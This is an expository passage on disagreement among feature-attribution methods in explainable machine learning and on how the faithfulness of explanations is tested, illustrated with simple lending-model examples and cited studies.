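The lack of an agreed measure matters most when two methods give a user different explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that many data scientists run into this problem and that most have no principled way to choose between the explanations. Much of the disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities that are all called importance. This doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since even two runs of the same method on the same model can rank the features differently.

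### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three US companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. They minded when two explanations had different top features, ranked features differently or gave a feature opposite signs. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They didn't mind differences in the numbers themselves, since 24 of the 25 thought that LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values weren't comparable.

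The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Four of them look only at the top $k$ features of each explanation:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of top features that the two explanations share.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare how two explanations order any features the user cares about. Rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

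They applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient and three other gradient-based methods. Gradient × input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from its baseline value. Its attributions add up to the change in output, as SHAP's do.

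On COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, a neural network predicted whether a risk-scoring program had rated each defendant high or low risk. For 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the rank correlation between their feature rankings was negative for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but it is a weak test on this dataset because two random lists of five of the seven features share 71% of their entries on average, and the researchers counted only values below 75% as real disagreement.

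The methods disagreed more on a classifier of news sentences. For most pairs of methods, less than 10% of the top 11 words held the same position in both rankings. The gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% expected by chance. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored patches of the image and had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. Rank agreement penalises a swap of two neighbouring features as heavily as a complete mismatch. Less strict versions of the measures showed slightly less disagreement.

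In a separate study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, compared conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts and gradient × input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and about a third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find something unexpected, like the copyright tag on the horse pictures.

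Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 respondents who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) used ad hoc rules or were unsure how to resolve them. The other two used a metric such as fidelity. With so few respondents, the percentage is only a rough estimate.

### What later studies found

Results from 2026 show that explanation methods still disagree. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The three methods gave similar patterns for the loan's duration and amount and for the status of the applicant's checking account. Elsewhere, they differed on the size or even the direction of a feature's importance.

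*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) finds that even a single method can explain the same prediction differently. When SHAP is rerun on the same model, its explanation of one confident loan refusal, also from German Credit, varies substantially from run to run. SHAP fills in missing features from a background sample of applicants, and with a common sample size of 100, the explanation still depends on which applicants are drawn. The overall size of the attributions can look stable while the top-ranked features keep changing. Summarising the background data with K-means, which replaces many applicants with a few typical ones, reduces this variation but doesn't make the explanations more accurate, and they can be far from those based on the full data.

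*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead keeps SHAP fixed and changes the model. It finds that models that make the same predictions still get different attributions, depending on the type of model. A bank could therefore replace its model with one of another type that makes the same decisions, and have to give its customers different reasons for them.

### Where the differences come from

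Even with an ideal implementation and a very simple model, two methods can still correctly rank the same features in opposite orders. Suppose a lender scores applicants by doubling their years in their job and adding their savings in thousands of pounds. An applicant with one year and £10,000 scores 12. The gradient ranks years first, with 2 for years and 1 for savings, because an extra year adds twice as much as an extra thousand pounds. Gradient × input ranks savings first, with 10 for savings and 2 for years, because most of the applicant's score comes from savings.

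*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the most commonly reported disagreements, such as those between gradient saliency and Kernel SHAP, are between methods with different settings. On this view, a conflict shows that a method is at fault only if the settings match, including the baseline and the way each method alters the input. This weakens the case that the explanations in the study by Krishna and colleagues were wrong, but it doesn't help the data scientists, who were treating the methods as interchangeable.

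The choice of baseline can change the explanation even within one method. For the lender who requires both a steady income and low debt (the AND rule), the Shapley values were 0.5 each with a baseline that had neither. Suppose instead that the baseline has a steady income but high debt. Adding steady income changes nothing, whether or not low debt is already there, so income gets 0. Adding low debt always raises the output from 0 to 1, so debt gets 1. If the baseline has low debt but no steady income, income gets all the credit. Each baseline is a reasonable point of comparison, but a user who sees only the final numbers can't tell which one the software used.

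LIME has a similar problem, because changing the size of its sampling neighbourhood moved the same applicant's coefficients between 0.5 and 1. Its explanations also depend partly on chance, because it usually samples its altered inputs at random. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) point out in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that a developer training an ordinary model would hold back some data to check the fit. They knew of no LIME software that did this, so LIME's line could fit the quirks of a small sample.

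Correlated features cause a deeper problem. Suppose half of all applicants have both a steady income and a permanent contract, and the other half have neither. The model uses only income. If SHAP fills in a missing feature using what the known ones imply, as Lundberg and Lee proposed, it can infer either feature from the other. For an applicant with both, the two features then get 0.25 each, on top of a base value of 0.5. If SHAP fills in missing features independently, income gets 0.5 and the contract gets 0. The independent version correctly shows which feature the model uses, but it tests the model on applicants who don't exist, such as those with a permanent contract and no steady income.

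A second model that used only the contract would make the same decisions about every real applicant. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves a theorem about this situation. When features are strongly correlated and equally good models rank them differently, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across the models, and complete, meaning it orders every pair of features. The proof is four lines long, and the paper includes a computer-checked version. In the example, a faithful ranking puts income first for one model and the contract first for the other. A stable ranking has to rank them equally, which makes it incomplete.

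Finally, a small change in the input can greatly change the explanation. Suppose a lender marks income and debt out of ten and uses the lower mark as the score. An applicant with 6.0 for income and 6.1 for debt scores 6.0, and the gradient attributes the score entirely to income. Swapping the two marks leaves the score at 6.0, but the gradient then attributes it entirely to debt. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019) that changes too small for a person to see could also substantially alter an image classifier's heatmap without changing the predicted label.

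Such jumps are awkward for a bank that has to give a refused customer a clear reason, and Longo and colleagues say that banks find it increasingly difficult to provide stable explanations as they adopt AI. In the example, though, the gradient correctly identifies the mark holding each applicant back. Shapley values with a baseline of zero for both marks give 3.0 to each mark for both applicants. This explanation is steadier, but it doesn't show which mark to raise. Stability and faithfulness can therefore conflict, and a test that rewards only stability would score the less informative answer higher.

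### One framework, and no best method

Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods, despite their different origins, all do the same kind of thing. Each one approximates the black box with a linear model in some neighbourhood of the input. In symbols, each finds

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x_0$ is the input, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models allowed as explanations. The random change $\xi$ comes from a neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, the loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ after that change, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these changes. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

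| Method | How it changes the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds extremely small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Scales all features by a fraction between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Scales all features by a fraction close to 1 | Slopes |
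| LIME | Switches features off, favouring small changes | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switches features off, favouring versions with almost all or almost none | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Singles out one feature at a time | Outputs |

The framework explains a pattern in the results of Krishna and colleagues. On tabular data, the gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did gradient × input and integrated gradients, while pairs that mixed the two groups disagreed. Han and colleagues show that on a linear model, methods that add noise recover the model's weights, while methods that scale features or switch them off recover each weight multiplied by the feature's value, as in the example with years and savings.

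They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over the input space. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood. The theorem is easy to check for the AND rule, which has only four possible inputs. The table shows what three linear explanations of the same approval predict for each kind of applicant.

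| Applicant | Lender's output | LIME, all versions weighted equally | LIME, very small neighbourhood | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady income only | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low debt only | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | 0 |

Any straight-line rule differs from the lender's output by at least 0.25 on at least one of the four rows. LIME with equal weights is off by 0.25 on every row. LIME with a very small neighbourhood is exact on three rows and off by 1 on the last. Kernel SHAP is exact for the applicant with both features and the one with neither, and off by 0.5 for the other two. Each method gives the best line for its own weighting of the rows, so which is best overall depends on which applicants matter.

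The theorem is less damaging than its name suggests. It guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood may be so far from the input that no user would ask about it. It also gives no such guarantee when the black box is simple enough to belong to $\mathcal{G}$, because then $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is zero. And the framework does not cover some widely used methods, including Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from a network's later layers.

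Han and colleagues compared explanation methods on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from data about countries. They altered the features that each method had rated as unimportant and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The best methods therefore depended on the choice of test, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a faithfulness test to choose between them.

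### When attributions are no better than guessing

The no free lunch theorem doesn't settle whether a user can rely on one chosen method to answer a particular question. An OR rule shows why she might not be able to. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has a steady income or low debt. For an applicant with both, compared with a baseline of neither, the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so both Shapley values are 0.5, the same as under the AND rule. Yet if the applicant lost her steady income, she would be refused under AND and still approved under OR. Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell which rule the lender uses.

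A different baseline can distinguish these two rules. Suppose SHAP averages over all applicants, and half of them have each feature, independently of the other. Each feature then gets 0.375 under AND and 0.125 under OR. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that changing the baseline can't solve the problem in general.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and their users often see this as an advantage.

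The user wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed by up to some distance $\delta$. She might want to know whether it would rise or fall, and she has to decide from the attribution alone. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test between two possible behaviours. The test's specificity is the chance that it correctly accepts the first behaviour when the model has it, and its sensitivity is the chance that it correctly detects the second. Both refer to the worst case over all the models the user might face. For any complete and linear method,

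$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each and already reaches this limit, so the attribution gives no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

The theorem requires the baseline to include some possible values of the feature outside the range the user is asking about. It also requires a set of possible models rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple two-piece linear behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size satisfy. The proof is for continuous features, although according to the paper, it would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the yes-or-no lenders, which only illustrate the problem.

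An example with one feature shows the idea behind the proof. Two lenders score applicants by income alone, and both give 0 to the baseline income of zero and 0.8 to an applicant who earns £50,000. One lender's score rises steadily with income, while the other's rises to 1 at £40,000 and then falls. Under completeness, income's attribution must be 0.8 in both cases, because that is the whole difference from the baseline score. But earning another £1,000 would raise the applicant's score with the first lender and lower it with the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build such pairs for any two behaviours near the input, by changing the model's outputs elsewhere until the attributions match.

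The plain gradient would tell these two lenders apart, because it depends only on what happens close to £50,000. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects sensitivity to a small enough change. There is no such guarantee for larger changes, so a user who wants to know about a salary of £80,000 can't rely on the gradient either.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that attributions can also fail on models that weren't built to defeat SHAP. They prove that for one very simple family of models, with a single feature and a random coefficient, the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising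 a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance.

The experiment makes the objection much harder to defend for neural networks. SHAP may still help when a user knows more about the model, for instance that it is linear. The experiment also concerns only questions about what would happen if a feature changed. SHAP's values still correctly divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline among the features.

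Bilodeau and colleagues assume that models can be complicated, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that giving one number to each feature fails even for extremely simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated features.

### The dispute over Shapley values

In *Explainability Is Not a Game* (2024), João Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argue that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter at all. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values are enough to fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They give examples of classifiers for which an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

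An invented example shows how this can happen. A lender gives a risk score of 1 to everyone with a steady income. People without one get 0 if their debt is low and 4 if it is high. For an applicant with a steady income and low debt, income alone determines the score, so her debt is irrelevant. If half of applicants have a steady income, half have low debt, and the two are independent, the average score is 1.5. Learning about her income first lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1, while learning about it after her debt raises it from 0.5 to 1. These two effects cancel, so income gets a Shapley value of 0, while debt gets −0.5.

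The Shapley values in the invented case are calculated correctly. Low debt does lower the expected risk of someone whose income is unknown, and Shapley values average over such states of partial knowledge. They were never meant to identify which features are sufficient, but people use them to judge whether a feature has any effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. In the invented case, the same reading would dismiss the only feature that decided the score.

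Another reply is to keep Shapley's formula and change the payoff. The payoff of a group of features can be 1 if the group fixes the prediction and 0 if it doesn't, instead of the expected output. Income then gets 1 and debt gets 0, as Marques-Silva and Huang would want, and they have since helped to develop a repair of this kind. Some ambiguity remains, because a single number per feature can't show whether one feature is enough to fix the prediction or both are needed. For an applicant with both features, each feature still gets 0.5 under both the AND and OR rules, even though either feature alone fixes the approval under OR, while AND requires both.

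### Do the proposed remedies work?

Averaging the results of several methods, the simplest remedy, makes sense only if the methods measure the same thing. Under the OR rule, removing one feature at a time gives each feature a score of 0, while its Shapley value is 0.5. The average, 0.25, is neither the effect of removing the feature nor its share of the outcome. Averaging many runs of one method with the same settings is much safer, because it reduces the noise from random sampling without changing what the score means.

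*XALIGN* more modestly proposes using agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique. This is reasonable if the methods could have produced different explanations. LIME and Kernel SHAP differ mainly in their weights, so their close agreement on image patches is weak evidence that either is right.

*The Attribution Impossibility* instead recommends DASH, a method that averages attributions across an ensemble of models. It proves that no other ensemble method can improve on DASH in one respect without doing worse in another. Averaging suits a scientist who wants to know which features help predict kidney disease. It is less useful to an applicant refused by a single model, because the average may give credit to a feature that model did not use. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes giving a group of correlated features a single score. In the example with income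 and contracts, this avoids an arbitrary split, but the user no longer learns which of the two the model used.

Choosing a method by task has better support. Han and colleagues recommend methods that add noise for continuous features, such as income in pounds, and methods that switch features off for yes-or-no features. They found none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values, such as a number of children. They judged each method by whether it can recover a model that is already simple. This is a minimum requirement, so meeting it doesn't show that the method works on a deep network.

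Bilodeau and colleagues go further and suggest skipping the attribution when the question is specific enough. A user who wants to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis can change the watermark many times and watch the output. Researchers in the horse study did this by cutting out and pasting in the copyright tag. Direct testing removes the need to interpret a score, but it requires access to the model and a question to test. An attribution can supply that question. The number of tests also grows quickly when several features may act together.

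The last group of remedies changes the model. A model whose output curves less sharply has steadier gradients, so gradient-based explanations change less when the input changes slightly. *The Trade-Off Between Accuracy and Agreement in AI Models* describes PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularizer), which trains a model so that different explanation methods agree about it, though the model loses some accuracy. But smoothing can't remove every conflict. The lender's model, which adds up years and savings, is perfectly smooth, and the gradient and gradient × input still rank its two features in opposite orders. Agreement produced by training also doesn't show that the explanations have become more faithful.

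A developer may not be able to avoid these choices by using whichever method scores highest on faithfulness for the model at hand, because faithfulness metrics disagree with each other too. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports this disagreement for classifiers of tabular data.

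## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is correct?

The models that most need explaining have no known correct explanation to compare against, because people who already knew how a model reached its output wouldn't need an explanation. This also means that when two faithfulness metrics disagree, nobody can look up which one is right. Researchers instead check for consequences that a correct explanation ought to have, such as a fall in the model's output when they delete the features the explanation ranks highest. Each of these checks can go wrong. Whether an explanation counts as correct also depends on whether it is supposed to describe the model or the world.

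### Correct about the model or about the world

Suppose an engineer wants to detect whether someone is speaking in a room beside a busy road. A microphone in the room picks up the speaker and the traffic, and a second microphone outside picks up only the traffic. The best model subtracts the outdoor recording from the indoor one. The outdoor recording alone doesn't show whether anyone is speaking, but the model does worse without it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

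Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe the simplest case. The target $z$ is either 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is noise that has nothing to do with $z$. The two features and the best model are

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

If $z$ is 1 and the noise is 3, the features are 4 and 3, and the model correctly outputs 1. With a baseline of zero for both features, their Shapley values are 4 and −3. The second feature's attribution is three times the size of the output, even though guessing $z$ from that feature alone would be no better than chance.

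The −3 correctly describes the model, since the formula subtracts the second feature, but it would be wrong to take it as evidence that the second feature is related to $z$. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that people routinely read attributions as evidence of such a relationship. They want methods to have the "statistical association property", which means that a feature gets a significant attribution only if it is statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and counterfactual explanations all lack this property.

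Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use a patient's age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high attribution for age might conclude that age affects the risk or, if she knows that it doesn't, that the model is faulty. Both conclusions would be wrong. An auditor of a hiring model faces the same difficulty, because a large attribution for sex could mean that the model favours one sex or that it removes the influence of sex from another feature.

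Even the statement that a model "uses" a feature is ambiguous here. Louder traffic reaches both microphones and cancels out, so the model's output stays the same, but editing only the outdoor recording changes the output. A simpler model wouldn't remove the ambiguity, since this one is already a single subtraction. Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights would mean something different if the two features were independent, because each would then contribute its own information.

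One method that passes their test, called Pattern, replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, which measures how the two vary together. If $z$ is equally often 1 and −1, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0. A scientist looking for signs of a disease would want the second feature to get 0, but a developer who deleted that feature because of its score would damage the model. Haufe and colleagues accept that these people need different explanations, and they present their property as necessary for certain uses, not as a full definition of correctness. A method that has the property could still highlight the copyright tag on the horse pictures, because the tag was associated with horses in that dataset.

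### Deleting features and watching the output

Most tests in use concern the model, and the most common ones delete features. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the two standard scores, deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed in 2018. To compute the deletion score, a researcher replaces the features with baseline values one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output at each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the top-ranked features matter, the output drops early and the area is small. For the insertion score, the researcher starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better.

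Two models that follow different rules can have the same Shapley values. For an applicant with both a steady income and low debt, each feature gets a value of 0.5 whether the lender requires both (AND) or at least one (OR).

| Features deleted | Output under AND | Output under OR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If straight lines join the points and the horizontal axis shows the fraction of features deleted, the area under the curve is 0.25 for AND and 0.75 for OR. The same attributions therefore get a good deletion score for one lender and a poor one for the other. Any explanation would get these scores, even one chosen by coin toss, because deleting either feature first gives the same result. A deletion score means little until the researcher compares it with the score of a random ranking for the same prediction.

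The test also ignores the size of the attributions. Scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give the same result as scores of 100 and −7, because only the order counts. *Sum-of-Parts* uses a stricter measure that takes size into account. For every group of features, it compares the actual fall in output when the group is deleted with the sum of the group's attributions, and it adds up the gaps. Under the AND rule, if income gets $a$ and debt gets $b$, the total error is

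$$|1-a| + |1-b| + |1-a-b|.$$

No choice of $a$ and $b$ brings this below 1. The Shapley values of 0.5 each reach that minimum, and so do the scores of 1 each from removing one feature at a time. The measure therefore gives no reason to prefer either explanation, and neither is accurate for every group. In the cases the researchers computed, the smallest possible error grew roughly exponentially with the number of features the rule multiplies together, partly because each new feature doubles the number of groups. The error comes from giving each feature a single number, so a better method of choosing those numbers could not remove it.

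A single ranking of features can also be inadequate. Suppose a lender gives a score of 1 to applicants with both a steady income and low debt, 0.6 to anyone else with a guarantor, and 0 to everyone else. For an applicant with all three features, the best single feature to insert is the guarantor, but the best pair is income and debt. No ranking can have the guarantor first and also have income and debt as its top two. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) makes the general point that a single importance map relies on one order being right for every number of features, and that otherwise a user would need a separate map for each number.

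The same paper proposes a method that searches directly for attributions with good insertion and deletion scores. This suits someone who wants to know which features best preserve the output. But once a method has optimised a score, a high score is no longer independent evidence that its explanation is right. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) tested this by optimising the insertion curve and then examining the network's internal calculations. A high insertion score shows that the pixels kept are enough to produce the output, but not that the network uses the same internal calculations as it does for the whole picture. The paper reports that even completely black inputs can be made to produce high confidence.

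### Inputs that the model never met in training

Deleting part of an image means putting something else in its place, and the result may be unlike anything in the training data. If the output then falls, the cause could be the missing information or the strangeness of the new image. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues that the common metrics don't account for this, and that researchers end up treating the metric as the ground truth.

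Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted parts of an image. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and calculates how much weight each patch should give to the others. They compared seven kinds of heatmap on 116 test scans, deleting patches in four ways: making them black, making them white, filling them with the lowest intensity in the scan, or masking them so that the network left them out of its calculation. The table gives the deletion scores of a random order and of the two best methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the network's attention weights with gradients, layer by layer.

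| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best heatmaps did hardly better than a random order, but with masking they did much better. The researchers think this is probably because the black value lay far outside the normal range of the scans, so the altered scans were unlike anything the network had been trained on. A researcher who had tried only black patches could have concluded that none of the heatmaps was faithful.

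Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but their results support this less well. The same two methods ranked highest all four times, and the differences between them were well within the margins of error. The network also classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. They rightly argue that an explanation should be faithful to a model whether the model is good or bad, but they acknowledge that the ranking might differ for a stronger model.

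The researchers also found that comparisons between methods can mislead, because some heatmaps explain one class, such as "malignant", while others show where the network attends regardless of class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score under masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. Part of Grad-CAM's lead over the heatmaps that ignore class therefore came from explaining a specific class. The scores were also hard to predict from how the maps looked. Most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion in malignant scans, yet their scores differed widely. The two best methods scored almost the same, although their maps of healthy scans were visibly different.

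To avoid strange inputs, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes a metric that uses an inpainting model, an image generator that fills missing areas with realistic content. The altered picture should look more natural, but the test then depends on a second black box. If the generator paints back the object that the researcher meant to delete, the classifier's output won't fall, and a correct explanation will look wrong.

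### Retraining the model or scrambling it

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed another solution, a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It deletes the top-ranked features from every image and trains a new model on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to the model. If the new model is much less accurate, the deleted features must have been useful. Poolpol and colleagues write that several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings on this test.

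Retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. In the earlier example, applicants have either both a steady income and a permanent contract or neither, and the model uses only income, so an explanation that names income is correct. But if a researcher deletes income and retrains, the new model can use the contract instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then score the correct explanation as worthless. It measures whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, which is useful to know but does not establish whether the explanation is correct. ROAR also rewards methods that highlight suppressor variables, such as the outdoor microphone, because a model retrained without them is less accurate.

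A later test called ROAD (Remove and Debias) tries to keep the altered images close to ordinary ones. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank explanation methods differently. It attributes the disagreement partly to the metrics, because they all rely on predictions for altered inputs.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a set of sanity checks for saliency methods. One check replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers. A heatmap meant to show what the network has learned should then change. Some methods failed because their maps were insensitive to the weights or to the training labels. Haufe and colleagues add that heatmaps often resemble the output of a simple edge detector. They also cite a controlled study in which methods favoured visually striking parts of an image whether or not those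 parts were informative, and even when those parts had been absent during training.

Passing this check proves little about whether a method is correct, although failing it is a bad sign. If a method passes, so does one that ranks the pixels in the opposite order, because its maps change just as much when the weights do. A failure can also be misleading. Gradient × input gives zero to any pixel whose value is zero, whatever the weights, so for a white digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one will both produce a map in the shape of the digit. The maps may look alike because of the picture, even if the scores inside the digit are quite different. The check therefore works best for ruling out bad methods, and only with a sensible measure of how similar two maps are.

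### Data with planted answers

Researchers can also test explanations on a dataset built so that they know which features determine the label. Longo and colleagues recommend such datasets, including CLEVR-XAI, and want more of them outside computer vision. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used simple artificial data that included suppressors, and many popular methods did poorly. Haufe and colleagues list later, more realistic datasets, including real brain scans with artificial lesions and a gender-balanced set of texts.

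However, a planted answer describes the data, and the model may have learned something else. If researchers had treated the animal as the right answer in the experiment with wolves and huskies, they would have marked LIME wrong for highlighting the snow, which the classifier actually used. An artificial lesion could cause the same problem if the editing left a faint outline that the model learned to detect. Researchers can reduce the risk by removing the planted feature and checking that the model's output changes.

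A safer test is to explain a model whose workings are already known, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their classifiers, which used at most ten words. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments by Riccardo Guidotti showing that an explanation can agree closely with a model's predictions and still be wrong about the reasons. As the number of features grew, methods that explain a prediction with a rule missed some of the features in the true rule. Attribution methods overlooked relevant features or gave them the wrong weight.

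If a method gets a simple, known case wrong, people have good reason to doubt it on a hospital's neural network. Getting the case right is weaker evidence. The method may still fail on the network because, as Haufe and colleagues say, artificial data can't cover every feature of real settings.

### Attempts at a standard

Since each test has its own weakness, several groups have tried to organise them. In a 2023 review, Nauta and colleagues divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, including correctness (faithfulness to the model), completeness, compactness, and coherence with what people already believe. Separating these is useful because they can conflict. A short explanation of a complicated model has to leave something out. An explanation that reveals a horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag is correct but clashes with what people expect, so a single overall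 grade would lower its score for being informative.

Software toolkits make the tests easier to run. Quantus offers more than 30 metrics in six categories, according to Longo and colleagues, so that researchers can compare methods reproducibly. OpenXAI, which Agarwal and colleagues released in 2022, generates artificial data and applies a range of metrics. A shared toolkit avoids the confusion that can arise when two teams program the same metric differently, but researchers still have to decide which metric to believe.

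Haufe and colleagues report that, with so many metrics available, developers could make their own method look especially faithful by choosing the one that suits it. Developers have less room to do this if they name the metric, the baseline and the replacement before running the test.

Like Moshkovitz and colleagues, Haufe and colleagues blame the habit of inventing methods before defining what they should do. Their example is LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues never said which features it ought to highlight, so the algorithm serves as its own definition of importance and can't be wrong. Haufe and colleagues propose starting with what a particular person needs to know, turning that into a formal requirement, designing a method to meet it, and then checking the method by proof and on data with known answers. They would assess robustness and similar qualities last.

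This would produce many definitions of correctness, which seems right because the doctor's question about age differs from the developer's. They acknowledge a weakness in the approach, which is that nobody can formally prove that a formal requirement captures what the person wanted. Their best evidence that the approach is feasible comes from Pattern and two newer methods, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, which extend Pattern's idea to non-linear models. These methods have the statistical association property only under stated conditions, so users still have to check whether their data meet them.

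### People and language models as judges

Many people judge an explanation by whether it makes sense. Of the 34 users whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 15 compared explanations with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks and 12 used quantitative metrics. An expert's opinion is valuable for judging whether the model reasons as it should, but it is a poor test of faithfulness because the expert may reject a correct explanation that reveals a pattern she didn't know about.

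People's expectations can influence which explanations they judge to be best. In a survey that Stefanowski describes, 148 people chose the best of several explanations for photographs of well-known animals, without being told which method had made each one. ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with typical examples, scored 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for two other methods. The respondents had also said which body parts they considered important for recognising each animal, and for some animals these answers correlated strongly with the explanations they preferred. ProtoPNet did well with people who thought stripes mattered for tigers and zebras. Because the survey measured plausibility, few respondents would have chosen a faithful explanation of a network that recognised tigers by the grass around them.

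Surveys are also slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the respondents with a large language model. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. They told it to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and three other methods, applied to four types of model for tabular data. This produced over 17,000 sets of ratings, far more than would be practical to collect from people.

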